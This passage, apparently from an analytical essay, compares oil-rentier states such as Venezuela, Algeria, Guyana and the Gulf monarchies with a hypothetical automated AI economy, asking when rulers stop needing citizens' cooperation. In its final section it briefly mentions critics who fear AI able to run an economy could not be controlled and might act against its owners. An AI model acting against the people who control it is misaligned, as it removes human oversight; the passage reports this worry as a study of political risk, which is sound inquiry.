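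Opponents of the cuts also have a reasonable case. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, an advocacy newsletter, treats the money cut from the dividend as a tax. By his estimate, the 2026 formula would have paid about $3,900 per person, so a family of four lost $10,800 whether it earned $40,000 or $400,000. Few legislatures would pass an income tax that took the same amount from both families.

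The principal of Alaska's fund has fared much better than the dividend, even though both were subject to the same governments and the same dependence on rent. Spending the principal would take another constitutional amendment, which needs two thirds of each chamber and a majority of voters. Chad's government abolished its Future Generations Fund with an ordinary law. Constitutional protection probably helped preserve Alaska's principal, although legislators were also less tempted to spend it while they had the earnings to spend.

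Alaskans lost part of a promised income but kept all their civil rights. They argued about the loss in a free press, took the governor to court and voted in the next election. One reason these rights held is that leaving a newspaper alone costs the treasury nothing, whereas paying the full dividend takes over a billion dollars a year from other uses. Another is that Alaska's rulers are subject to federal law. A governor who closed the legislature would face federal courts and, in the end, federal troops. In the inequality, G is small for most civil rights and X is enormous, so a low cooperation share hardly matters.

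### Venezuela after 1958

Venezuela was already one of the world's largest oil exporters in the 1920s, when it was ruled by a dictator. It became a lasting democracy only after an uprising in January 1958 drove out a later dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez. The main parties agreed to respect election results, and the country adopted a new constitution in 1961. For the next four decades, oil revenue usually funded more than half of the budget, while presidents from rival parties handed power to each other.

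Oil may even have helped democracy. Ross describes the political scientist Thad Dunning's theory that oil favors democracy in very unequal countries. The rich fear that poor voters will take their property, but oil money lets an elected government spend on the poor without taxing the rich. This bargain was already failing before 1999. Oil income per person had fallen steeply since the early 1980s, poverty had spread, and soldiers had killed hundreds of people during riots in 1989.

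Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup, won the presidency in December 1998. He wanted an elected assembly to write a new constitution. The 1961 constitution did not provide for this, but the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on the idea, and his supporters won more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats in July 1999. The assembly declared a judicial emergency and began to remove judges. Voters approved the new constitution in December, and the assembly then replaced Congress and the Supreme Court with bodies it had chosen.

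The new constitution contained a long list of rights and a strict separation of powers. The government got around the constitution mainly by controlling who interpreted it. In 2004 the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 by a simple majority and filled the new seats with allies. Voters refused to abolish presidential term limits in 2007, so Chávez held another referendum in 2009 and won. He had also tightened his control of the state oil company after the strike of 2002–03.

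Chávez died in 2013, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, had much less oil money and fewer votes. The opposition won two thirds of the legislature in December 2015. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing legislature appointed 13 new supreme court judges. The court then suspended enough opposition members to end the two-thirds majority, and later struck down nearly every important law the new legislature passed. In 2016 the electoral authorities halted a drive for a referendum to recall Maduro, although the constitution allowed such referendums. In March 2017 the court briefly claimed the legislature's powers for itself.

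Elections were the last constraint to fail. After the July 2024 presidential election, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing results from individual polling stations. The opposition collected and published tally sheets from more than four fifths of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning about two thirds of the vote. The court upheld Maduro's victory.

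In January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Venezuela's constitution requires an election within 30 days if a president is permanently absent, and lets the vice president fill a temporary absence for up to 180 days. The supreme court put the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge without saying which rule applied. Even the longer period ended in early July 2026. The legislature rewrote the oil law before the end of January to give private companies more control and access to arbitration, so foreign investors regained legal protection well before voters did.

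Venezuela's decline does not follow oil income very closely. Chávez took control of the courts in 1999, when oil had recently sold for about $10 a barrel, and enlarged the supreme court as prices rose. Maduro disabled the legislature after prices crashed. The boom helped pay for popular social programs and made elections easier to win, but the cooperation share had been low since well before 1958. The change in the 1990s was that many Venezuelans stopped thinking the old parties and their judges were worth defending.

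### Oil discoveries in twelve countries

Norway and Venezuela differ in so many ways that comparing them proves little. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) uses the synthetic control method to seek a fairer comparison for each of several oil producers. The method compares each producer with a weighted average of countries that had no similar oil shock, with weights chosen to match the producer's democracy score and other characteristics in the years before the shock. Colombia's weighted average, for example, is 88 percent Spain, with small amounts of Zambia, Tanzania and Nepal. If the producer's democracy score diverges from that of the weighted average after the shock, oil is a possible reason.

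They dated the shock from the year oil discoveries peaked, because that depends more on geology than on politics. They began with 15 developing countries and dropped three whose twins matched them poorly. The table shows some of the results about 25 years after the peak, on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

| Country | Peak of discoveries | Actual score | Twin's score |
|---|---|---|---|
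| Cameroon | 1977 | −4.0 | 5.1 |
| Republic of Congo | 1984 | −4.0 | 3.8 |
| Sudan | 1980 | −6.3 | 4.3 |
| Vietnam | 1975 | −7.0 | 5.7 |
| Brazil | 1975 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Colombia | 1992 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| India | 1974 | 9.0 | 9.7 |

On average, democracy was 8 percent lower than it would have been without the peak. Masi and Ricciuti then repeated the analysis for each comparison country as if it had also had an oil shock, to see how large a gap could arise by chance. The gaps for India and Colombia were no larger than many of these false ones. India and Colombia were also the only two countries that had been highly democratic beforehand, so Masi and Ricciuti conclude that strong democracies are not harmed.

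Drago and Laine cite this result just before they turn to Norway, but Norway is not in the sample. Neither India nor Colombia has ever been a rentier state. In the years before the peak, resource rents were 2.3 percent of GDP in India and 6.6 percent in Colombia, compared with 40 percent in the Republic of Congo. India still imports most of its oil, and both democracies, like Norway, kept taxing their citizens.

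The autocracies present problems as well. Sudan did not export oil until 1999, and Chad, also in the study, did not until 2003, so oil revenue cannot explain why they lagged behind their twins in the 1980s. India's twin is about half Japan and 43 percent Costa Rica, and was more than five times as rich as India. Masi and Ricciuti also suggest a different mechanism from the cooperation argument, in which rulers tighten control when discoveries decline because less oil is left to share. When they used the first giant discovery instead, they had data for only six countries, including India but not Colombia.

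Other researchers disagree about oil's general effect on democracy. *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus* (Bergougui and Murshed, 2020) covers 95 developing countries from 1932 to 2014 and finds that the effect depends on the rule of law, which supports Masi and Ricciuti. The finding is a little circular, because the rule of law is itself part of democracy. The paper also describes a study by Liou and Musgrave that used synthetic controls on another small group of countries and found little evidence that oil systematically prevents democracy.

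### Old institutions, taxpayers or outside courts

The history of transitions gives some support to the idea that political rights must come before oil rents. According to Ross, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully became a democracy between 1960 and 2008. Venezuela did so just before that period, but its democracy eventually failed.

Rights that predate a windfall can still fail, because the windfall can damage the institutions meant to contain it. Chad passed its revenue law four years before the oil flowed and gutted it two years after. Ross also cites research, including his own on timber booms in Southeast Asia, in which politicians dismantled institutions that had worked well, because those institutions restricted their access to the rents. Older rights may be more secure, since people who have used their rights for generations are quicker to notice a breach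 and readier to believe that others will resist. But Botswana's constitution was almost as new as Chad's law when its resource revenue arrived.

The other two explanations are a tax base that remained after the rents arrived and an outside legal order that the ruler could not escape.

| Case | Were rights older than the rents? | Did the government still need taxpayers? | Was there an outside legal order? | Result |
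|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes, by generations | Yes | Some European law | Rights held |
| Botswana | Yes, by about five years | Only partly | Little | Mostly held |
| Alaska | Yes, by about a decade | Hardly | Yes, federal | Civil rights held, dividend cut |
| Venezuela | No | Only partly | Weak | Rights failed |

A remaining tax base explains well why rights held in Norway, and probably in India and Colombia too. It only partly explains Botswana's case and can't explain Alaska's. A tax base also isn't enough by itself to protect rights, since President Saied closed Tunisia's parliament even though Tunisians paid taxes.

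Federal law is a powerful constraint on Alaska's government because the state cannot leave the United States. An outside court that depends on a ruler's consent can constrain him only while he has reasons to stay under its authority. Venezuela belonged to the Inter-American human rights system, whose court ruled in 2008 that the government had wrongly dismissed three judges. Venezuela's supreme court declared the ruling unenforceable, and in 2012 the government gave notice that it was leaving the treaty that gave the court jurisdiction.

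The federal government, which is funded by taxes from more than 300 million people, also protects rights in Alaska by backing the state's courts. Alaska therefore shows that a larger government that is not a rentier can hold a rentier government to its promises, but it does not show what would happen if both were rentiers.

Botswana is the hardest case for the cooperation argument, because rights survived there with a modest tax base and no outside power to enforce them. Diamonds never supplied 90 percent of its budget, as oil did in the Gulf, and its ruling party did not lose a national election until 2024. Still, the constitution constrained the government for half a century, even though the government had little financial reason to obey it.

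### Guyana since 2019

Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people on the north coast of South America, began producing oil in December 2019. It was already a democracy, but not a secure one. A year earlier the government had lost a confidence vote by one vote, and the constitution required an election within three months. The election took place almost a year late, in March 2020. An election official then announced false totals for the largest district, and it took five months, a recount and heavy foreign pressure to get the opposition's candidate, Irfaan Ali, into office.

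The Caribbean Court of Justice, which sits in Trinidad and is Guyana's highest court of appeal, upheld both the confidence vote and the recount. Guyana is therefore bound by a stronger outside legal order than Venezuela is, although it could withdraw from the court, whereas Alaska could not withdraw from the United States. Its government also has a reason to care about foreign opinion, because Venezuela claims about two thirds of Guyana's territory. The government that gave way in 2020 had received almost no oil money, so that crisis does not show how Guyana's institutions would hold up under oil wealth.

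The rents are now arriving quickly. Withdrawals from the national oil fund paid for more than a third of the 2025 budget. In 2021 the government replaced the law governing the fund and cut the fund's public oversight committee from 22 members to nine, and in 2024 it changed the formula to allow larger withdrawals. It has also announced cash grants for every adult and reduced income tax. These steps are lawful and popular, but they make the government less dependent on its taxpayers.

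Ali won a second term in September 2025. International observers described the voting as orderly but criticized the governing party for using the advantages of office. The opposition could not formally choose its leader in parliament until the following January. It chose Azruddin Mohamed, who was by then fighting extradition to the United States.

In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice upheld Guyana's constitutional limit of two presidential terms. President Ali will reach that limit at the election due in 2030, after a decade of oil income.

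## Whether rights return when oil income falls or oil workers strike

A fall in oil income doesn't by itself give people more to withhold, although the cooperation argument predicts that rights should improve. Suppose a ruler collects 80 from oil and 20 in taxes, and his oil income then halves. The cooperation share rises from 20 percent to a third only because total revenue has fallen, and taxpayers still contribute 20. If the other terms in the earlier inequality are unchanged, the left side stays at 6, below the temptation of 8, so the right fails both before and after the slump.

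A slump could still help restore rights indirectly. A ruler with less money for salaries and soldiers has more to fear from a revolt, and the right would hold if F doubled from 4 to 8. He might also replace the lost income with taxes, which would have to rise from 20 to about 33. Algeria had a revolt after a price collapse, and several Gulf monarchies have introduced taxes since 2018.

### Algeria's constitution and the price of oil

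After Algeria became independent from France in 1962, the National Liberation Front ruled as the only legal party. Oil and gas brought in nearly all of the country's export earnings, which fell by about two fifths in 1986. The table gives the yearly average price of Brent crude, a standard benchmark, without adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Price per barrel | What happened in Algeria |
|---|---|---|
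| 1985 | $28 | One-party rule |
| 1986 | $14 | Export earnings collapse |
| 1988 | $15 | Riots in October |
| 1989 | $18 | New constitution allows rival parties |
| 1992 | $19 | Army-backed authorities cancel an election |
| 1996 | $21 | New constitution limits presidents to two terms |
| 2008 | $97 | Parliament removes the limit |
| 2011 | $111 | Government lifts the state of emergency |
| 2016 | $44 | The two-term limit returns |
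| 2019 | $64 | Mass protests drive out the president |

Events in Algeria from 1986 to 1989 fit the idea that a slump in oil income makes revolt more dangerous. Dris (2021), in *Algeria*, attributes the riots of October 1988 to the cost of living, shortages, unemployment and corruption. The army put down the riots, and official figures in MERIP's *Chadli's Perestroika* (1990) give 159 dead and 7,000 arrested. President Chadli Bendjedid then introduced a constitution that allowed opposition parties and independent unions. Many of the rioters were unemployed young people with no labor or taxes to withhold, so their leverage was the threat of more riots.

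Infighting in the ruling party also mattered. Bendjedid used the crisis to push aside his opponents there, according to Fanack's *Crisis and Reform under Bendjedid*. The slump helps explain the crowds' anger, but it explains less well why the president responded with a constitution when he could have relied on the army.

In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front, an Islamist party, won 188 of the 228 seats decided in the first round of Algeria's parliamentary elections. The army forced Bendjedid out, and on January 12, 1992, the authorities cancelled the second round. They then banned the party and declared a state of emergency. The civil war that followed killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people. The generals feared losing power, and many secular Algerians feared that an Islamist government would never hold another election. Oil had little to do with these events, and its price was about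 the same as in 1989.

Dris explains the failure in economic terms. The elite that controlled the rents could accept rival parties, but it resisted the market reforms of 1989 to 1991, which might have created independent employers and workers with bargaining power. Algeria therefore had competitive elections for a time while its government still depended on oil income. Dris also cites the political scientist Hartmut Elsenhans, who argues that foreign powers sustain rentier regimes with aid and loans when prices fall. That fits Algeria in 1994, when oil was at $16 a barrel and the government got help from the International Monetary Fund and postponed its debt payments. The government could then keep fighting the war without first bargaining with taxpayers. But the reforms lasted only two years, and the generals would probably have stopped the Islamists even if the economy had been freer.

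Algeria adopted its two-term limit in the middle of that war, in Article 74 of the 1996 constitution. MERIP's *Introducing Algeria's President for Life* (2009) notes that the limit made the country an exception in North Africa. In November 2008, when President Abdelaziz Bouteflika was near the end of his second term, parliament removed the limit without debate by 500 votes to 21, Human Rights Watch reported. Oil had already fallen from $147 a barrel in July to under $60, but the boom had left the government with about $143 billion in foreign reserves. The money made it easier to ignore critics, though Ben Ali had ended term limits in Tunisia without such reserves.

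When the term limit came back in February 2016, oil was near $32 a barrel and reserves were shrinking fast. Bouteflika had also had a stroke in 2013, and JURIST's *Algeria adopts constitutional reforms* (2016) mentions doubts that he would finish his fourth term. The people around him had a reason to want a limit on whoever came next. The limit didn't bar Bouteflika from running again, because it didn't count the terms he had already served.

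Algeria's state of emergency is a clear exception to the pattern. President Bouteflika lifted it in February 2011, when oil was above $100 a barrel, because revolutions had just overthrown the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. He also had the money to subsidize food, and did so.

Bouteflika's attempt to run for a fifth term in 2019 set off the Hirak, a protest movement that drew huge crowds every Friday. He resigned in April, after the army turned against him. The oil price, at $64, was not low by historical standards, but Kubinec and Milner (2024), in *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, show that the price Algeria needed to balance its budget had risen from under $80 to more than $120 within a decade, as its population grew without a rise in output.

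Kubinec and Milner also ran an online experiment with 9,721 Algerians during the protests. Respondents entered what they spent on fuel and taxed goods, and some then learned how much more they would pay in Tunisia, which had a democracy but little oil. Those who saw the comparison rated their own government's performance more highly, but on average they were no less willing to protest. Wealthy respondents became less willing and poor ones more willing. The experiment took no benefits away, so it cannot show how people would react to a cut, but it suggests that they can appreciate cheap fuel and still want to choose their president.

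### Oil prices and freedom across countries

In 2006 the American columnist Thomas Friedman proposed a "First Law of Petropolitics", which holds that in oil-dependent states, freedom shrinks as the oil price rises and grows as it falls. *Friedman's First Law fails* (Townsend 2009) looked at countries where oil makes up a large share of the economy and concluded that the price does not predict freedom. *The First Law of Petropolitics* (Wacziarg 2012) tested the claim on data from 1961 to 2007, using several statistical methods and many groups of countries, and also found "strictly no evidence" for it.

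Oil prices are useful for testing whether rights return when oil income falls, because they are largely outside any one government's control. But they only roughly track how much a ruler can spend. In November 2008, for example, Algeria had a full treasury even though oil prices were falling. Similarly, a country that pumps less oil each year may earn no more when prices rise.

Averages can also hide effects that appear only in some kinds of regime. *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, by Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei, finds that windfalls make moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic, while democracies and the most entrenched autocracies hardly change. Kazakhstan is one of their examples. As oil prices rose, its president issued a law in 2002 with strict conditions for registering parties, and the number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year.

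Studies that measure revenue directly get a different result from Wacziarg's. Ross reports that Wilson Prichard and colleagues, using improved data on what governments collect, found that resource revenue had a large effect on how long autocracies last. This is compatible with the price tests if, as Ross thinks, income has this effect only when it stays high for many years. Most of these tests also assume that a fall in income has the opposite effect of a rise. It may not, since a ruler who built up his police during a boom still has them in the slump.

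### Value-added tax and Oman's income tax

Krane's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* reports that when oil prices were weak, from 1986 to 2004, none of the six Gulf monarchies raised energy prices or brought back the taxes it had dropped during the boom. Some rulers did make political concessions in those years. In 1992 Saudi Arabia got a written basic law and an appointed advisory council, and Kuwait's parliament returned. Bahrain held elections in 2002. Taxpayers cannot have forced these changes, because hardly anyone paid taxes. The Gulf War of 1990–91 explains the Saudi and Kuwaiti changes better than the oil price does.

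Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates introduced a value-added tax of 5 percent in January 2018. Bahrain followed in 2019 and Oman in 2021. Saudi Arabia tripled its rate to 15 percent in July 2020, after the pandemic pushed oil prices down, and Bahrain doubled its rate in 2022. By 2023, taxes on goods and services brought in roughly a fifth of Saudi government revenue.

Saudis did not get a vote in return for the tax. Their last municipal elections were in 2015, before it took effect. The Emirates enlarged the list of citizens who may vote for half of their federal council, from about 224,000 in 2015 to 399,000 in 2023, but the rulers decide who is on the list and the council only gives advice. According to Krane, governments mostly responded to complaints about higher prices with more repression. Cautious Saudis complained by posting portraits, without any text, of the late King Abdullah,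 whom they remembered as generous.

Kuwait's experience suggests that citizens can use representation to avoid taxation, as well as gain it in return for paying taxes. Kuwait's elected members of parliament opposed VAT, and the country still had none when the emir closed parliament in 2024.

People also have little power to withhold VAT. Shops collect it at the till, so customers can avoid paying only by not buying. Much of it comes from foreign residents, who have even less leverage. VAT therefore raises s in the inequality but leaves w close to zero. An income tax that people paid directly might make more difference, as the door-to-door property tax did in the Congolese city Weigel studied.

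Oman will be the first Gulf state to introduce a personal income tax. The sultan issued the law in June 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2028. According to Decree (2025), a publisher of Omani laws, he issued it "after presentation to Majlis Oman", the legislature, which has one elected and one appointed chamber. This wording does not mention the legislature's consent.

*The Personal Income Tax Law* (Al-Farsi 2026) explains that Oman will tax annual income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) at 5 percent, for Omanis and foreigners alike. Someone who earns 60,000 rials and spends 8,000 on school fees and medical bills would owe 500 rials, less than 1 percent of income. Employers will deduct the tax from salaries, so most people who owe it will never handle the money. Al Mukrashi reports in *Oman* that the tax authority expects about 99 percent of the population to pay nothing.

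The people who do pay are the rich, and some of them could move to Dubai. Bates and Lien would expect a government to listen to these taxpayers, but the taxpayers can probably get what they want in private, without an elected assembly. Eight years of VAT is also a short trial, given that England's kings and parliaments quarreled over taxes for centuries before 1688.

### The disruption of Gulf exports in 2026

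On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Iran struck back at the Gulf states and cut off most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. Traffic fell from around 100 ships a day to barely a dozen, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. Oil prices rose, but The National's *Why the Gulf’s economy has defied early war predictions* (2026) explains that high prices do not help a country that cannot export. A test based on the oil price would therefore wrongly record a windfall for Kuwait.

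Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to the Red Sea, yet its oil sector was 24.7 percent smaller in April to June than a year earlier, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia's economy shrinks by 4.8% amid Iran war* (2026). In October the International Monetary Fund expected the Gulf economies to shrink by 4.8 percent over the year, according to Nagraj's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026).

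Governments responded by cutting some spending. Alhurra's *Gulf States Tighten Their Belts* says Qatar reduced several departments' budgets by as much as 30 percent and its foreign aid by about 85 percent. The Yeshiva World's *ECONOMIC BLOW* attributes the 30 percent figure to three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Kuwait budgeted for a deficit of about $31.9 billion, but its investment authority holds more than $1 trillion, enough to cover a deficit of that size for thirty years. RANE's *Gulf Arab States Shaken by Iran War Plan Economic Pivot* (2026) predicted in March that richer governments would offer citizens more subsidies and public jobs. No Gulf ruler appears to have made political concessions.

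Repression increased instead. By June the Gulf states had arrested more than 1,000 people over war-related expression, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026). Many had only filmed or shared videos of attacks. Kuwait made "false rumors" about the military punishable by up to ten years in prison. Bahrain stripped 69 people and their families of nationality, and the next day its parliament passed a royal decree barring court challenges to such decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Bahrain Sweeping Arrests Amid Conflict* (2026) reports that Bahraini prosecutors also sought the death penalty in some cases.

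The crackdown began too early for lost income to have caused it. Qatar announced 313 arrests in the first ten days of the war, before the war could have strained its finances much. The Emirates, which can send some oil through a port outside the strait, announced at least 375. The governments were reacting to Iranian missiles and to people who seemed to sympathize with Iran. Governments with plenty of taxpayers also censor in wartime. The episode does show that a state with enough savings can lose much of its oil income for months without having to ask its citizens for anything. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) warns, however, that the war is reducing those savings, which were meant for the years after oil.

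### The oil strikes in Iran and Venezuela

Oil workers can cut a ruler's income much more directly than taxpayers can. The figures below are approximate because governments and strikers disputed them at the time.

| | Iran, 1978–79 | Venezuela, 2002–03 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the strike | 5.8 million barrels a day | 3 million barrels a day |
| Lowest output | Under 0.5 million | About 0.2 million |
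| Who led it | Refinery and oilfield workers, with office staff | Managers and engineers |
| Dismissals | Threats, with little effect | About 18,000, nearly half the company |
| Result | The Shah fled in January 1979 | Hugo Chávez stayed in power |

Both strikes stopped more than nine tenths of production, so the size of the cut does not explain why only one succeeded. The Shah's government never found replacements for the strikers. In November 1978 a new military government sent troops to the oilfields, arrested strike leaders and threatened to dismiss the rest. Many workers went back, and output recovered to more than 3 million barrels a day, but they walked out again in December. Naval technicians could not run the fields, and foreign specialists began to leave, especially after gunmen killed an American oil manager in Ahvaz.

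The strikers also had wide public support. Bank clerks, customs officers and civil servants were on strike too, and bazaar merchants gave the oil workers money. In early January 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, sent a delegation to persuade the oil workers to pump enough fuel for Iranian homes. Exports did not resume, but the public suffered less from the cold. Soldiers were deserting by then, and in February the army declared itself neutral. The strike deprived the Shah of the income that had let him rule without depending on the public, but it did not bring him down by itself, since millions of people had marched against him in December.

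In Venezuela, a business federation and the main union confederation called a strike in December 2002 to force Chávez out. Many of the state oil company's manual workers stayed on the job, and the government brought in retired employees, soldiers and foreign contractors to work with them. A replacement crew took over a tanker that its captain had anchored in protest, and Brazil sent a shipload of gasoline. Chávez could count on the army because a failed coup that April had shown him which officers to remove.

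Chávez also kept the support of many poor Venezuelans, who saw the strike as an attempt by the rich to finish what the coup had begun. The strike collapsed in early February. By the middle of the year output was back to about 2.5 million barrels a day, and in 2004 Chávez won a recall referendum with 59 percent of the vote. But the strike hurt the economy, which was about a quarter smaller in the first three months of 2003 than a year earlier, and the state oil company never fully replaced the skills it had lost.

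The share of the work that the ruler could replace (r in the inequality) stayed near zero in Iran but rose within weeks in Venezuela. The chance that people would act together (p) was also much higher in Iran.

Neither strike did much to secure constitutional rights. Venezuela's 1999 constitution guarantees the right to strike, but the government called the strike sabotage and dismissed workers through newspaper notices. Iran's 1979 constitution guaranteed a free press unless it harmed the principles of Islam, and the new rulers soon broke up the independent councils that oil workers had formed during the revolution. Iran's oil workers had been powerful enough to remove one ruler, but they could not constrain the next, who had the oil income again and many more armed supporters.

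### Coal miners and oil workers

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that the way countries moved their energy affected how much democracy their workers could win. Around 1900, industrial countries ran on coal. Many miners dug it, often underground and out of their managers' sight, and railways carried it to the cities along a few main lines. If miners, railwaymen and dockers stopped work together, factories and power stations shut down within weeks. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers win the vote and the welfare state.

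Oil needs far fewer workers than coal to supply the same amount of energy. It comes to the surface under pressure or by pump, so its workers stay above ground, where they are easier to supervise. Pipelines also replace much of the work of railwaymen. Tankers can change course at sea, so if a strike closes one port, buyers can order oil from another country.

About 37,000 oil workers, fewer than one in two hundred of Iran's workers, shut down the country's oil exports, although Mitchell's account seems to imply that oil workers are weak. The flexibility he describes mainly benefits buyers. When Iranian oil stopped, Saudi Arabia pumped more, and customers could get much of what they needed elsewhere, though at a higher price. The Shah had no such substitute for his lost oil revenue. Nearly all of Iran's oil exports left through one terminal, on Kharg Island, so a few people at a few points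 could cut off most of his income.

The same concentration makes oil workers easier to control. A government cannot guard every shop and farm, but it can put soldiers around an oil terminal, pay the crews well and train replacements. Coal strikes could fail too. British miners lost major strikes in 1926 and 1984–85, the second partly because the government had stockpiled coal. Mitchell's account is also hard to reconcile with countries such as the Soviet Union, which burned large amounts of coal under a dictatorship.

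Workers at Aramco, the American-owned company that then ran Saudi Arabia's oilfields, went on strike in 1953 and again in 1956. After the second strike, King Saud banned strikes by decree, and they are still illegal.

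## What carries over to an economy without human labor

Iran's oil strike hurt the Shah because he could not replace the strikers, and he fell once his soldiers would no longer fight for him. A ruler with automated oilfields and an automated army would have neither problem. This is partly why Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken ordinary people more than oil has. Some differences between oil and AI support their view, others count against it, and a few matter less than they seem to.

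The comparison assumes that people still control the machines. Some critics of *The Intelligence Curse* think that AI able to run a whole economy would be too dangerous for anyone to control. If they are right, the history of oil states offers little guidance, because their rulers never depended on a resource that could act against them.

### Soldiers, police and officials

Oil money frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers, but he still needs people to carry out his orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, points out that a human operator can control only one drone, works at human speed and may refuse an unethical order. Armies have ordinary military reasons to remove these limits. For example, an enemy can jam the radio link to a remote pilot, but a drone that flies itself needs no link.

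*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because machines are faster and may be cheaper. It also asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not report an attack.

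The online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* concedes that no dictator will personally command an entirely robotic army, since robots still need maintenance, supplies and organization. But a government that needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it. The remaining technicians would be in a similar position to the crews at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal. Each could do a lot of damage by stopping work, but a government can watch and pay a few hundred technicians much more easily than a conscript army.

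Existing law protects human control only in a limited sense. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the countries that have joined the main treaty on inhumane weapons agree that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. American policy requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. One general who sends out a thousand drones could meet both standards. The general would be accountable for the order, but using drones in place of a thousand soldiers removes a thousand people who could have refused it.

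In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Elites also had their own reasons to want healthy, educated workers. If machines replace those workers, in his account, elites have no material reason to support public schools, a basic income or equal political institutions. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case.

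He also expects AI to make unrest rarer. He cites research which found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases help quell it. Drago and Laine make a similar argument. An uprising in Oman led to schools and clinics, but they doubt that a revolt could do the same against a government that can detect nearly every plot and has cheap autonomous drones. If they are right, people could threaten neither the ruler's revenue nor his position, and the penalty from outsiders would be the only term in the earlier inequality left to restrain him.

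### Foreign buyers and protectors

Oil states sell most of their oil abroad, and several rely on foreign armies. That dependence helped Kuwaitis regain their parliament in 1992. The United States and China have large markets and powerful armies of their own, so outsiders have the least influence over the two countries where AI income is likely to be greatest.

Countries that import their AI would be much more exposed. Carvalho warns that foreign companies could control most of a country's "cognitive labor force" and withdraw it, with the effect of a national strike. The government would also lose income tax as jobs disappeared, and it would struggle to tax foreign companies that can record their profits in tax havens. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), which compares AI with oil, notes that companies now help governments build "sovereign AI", which gives the companies a kind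 of control that used to belong to states. Oil exporters were in a similar position before they nationalized the industry.

A government's dependence on an AI supplier would not necessarily help the public. Exxon had great influence over Chad, but it sided with the government when the World Bank tried to enforce the oil revenue law. An AI supplier might insist on being paid and having its data centers protected, but take no interest in how the courts treat anyone else.

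### Depletion and price swings

Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that owners of AI would have no such reason. The Gulf's record suggests that citizens would lose less from the absence of this incentive than one might think, since planning for life after oil led Qatar to create a commercial court for investors but not to give citizens a lasting right to vote.

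Price swings matter even less. Algeria adopted its 1989 constitution after oil prices collapsed, but slumps elsewhere rarely restored rights. A ruler with a steady income from AI would therefore face fewer budget crises, but people would lose few chances to regain their rights. His income might not be steady anyway, since chips wear out and models go out of date.

### Who would receive the income

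Some critics object that AI is nothing like an oil deposit. Oil left in the ground for ten years stays valuable, but a model can lose most of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. An AI company therefore has to keep investing and may never collect much rent. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a part owner, as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

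Carvalho considers both possibilities. In the first, advanced AI remains so expensive that only a few companies can build it. The government finances and guards these companies and limits competition among them, until company and state can no longer be told apart. In the second, AI becomes cheap enough for anyone to run. He took this more seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025. The leading developers could then no longer coerce anyone by cutting off access. Other companies might still become very powerful by selling services built on AI, as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment.

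Even if competition makes AI models almost free, the income may go to whoever owns the hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models production as needing both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other, so if AI makes thinking plentiful, hardware becomes the bottleneck and its share of income rises toward 100 percent.

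The table uses one version of their formula, Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/S), where Y is output, K is hardware and S is the supply of thinking.

| Hardware (K) | Thinking (S) | Output (Y) | Share of income going to hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 1 | 99 | 1.98 | 99% |

The critics are probably right that "rentier" is the wrong word for many AI companies, since income from robots that any company can build is not rent in the strict sense. But their objection doesn't affect the main argument, because the cooperation share depends on whether the ruler needs people's work. It would be just as low if a thousand competing companies owned the robots.

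Private ownership could still make a difference, because a government that had to tax private AI companies would depend on somebody for revenue, unlike one that owned the machines. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took the rents from foreign companies in the 1970s. However, those companies' shareholders mostly lived abroad, while many owners of AI companies are citizens who can finance campaigns at home. Carvalho expects governments to agree on taxes with AI companies, which would give the companies a large say in public spending.

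The merchant in Bates and Lien's model won concessions in much the same way, and they did little for the farmer. AI companies would probably demand secure property and reliable commercial courts. They might also want a constitution that stops a rival from capturing the government. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on such divisions within the elite. These divisions are perhaps the most realistic hope for rights in an automated economy, since the wealthy people who secured the settlement of 1688 were also protecting themselves.

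### Democracies whose taxpayers stop earning

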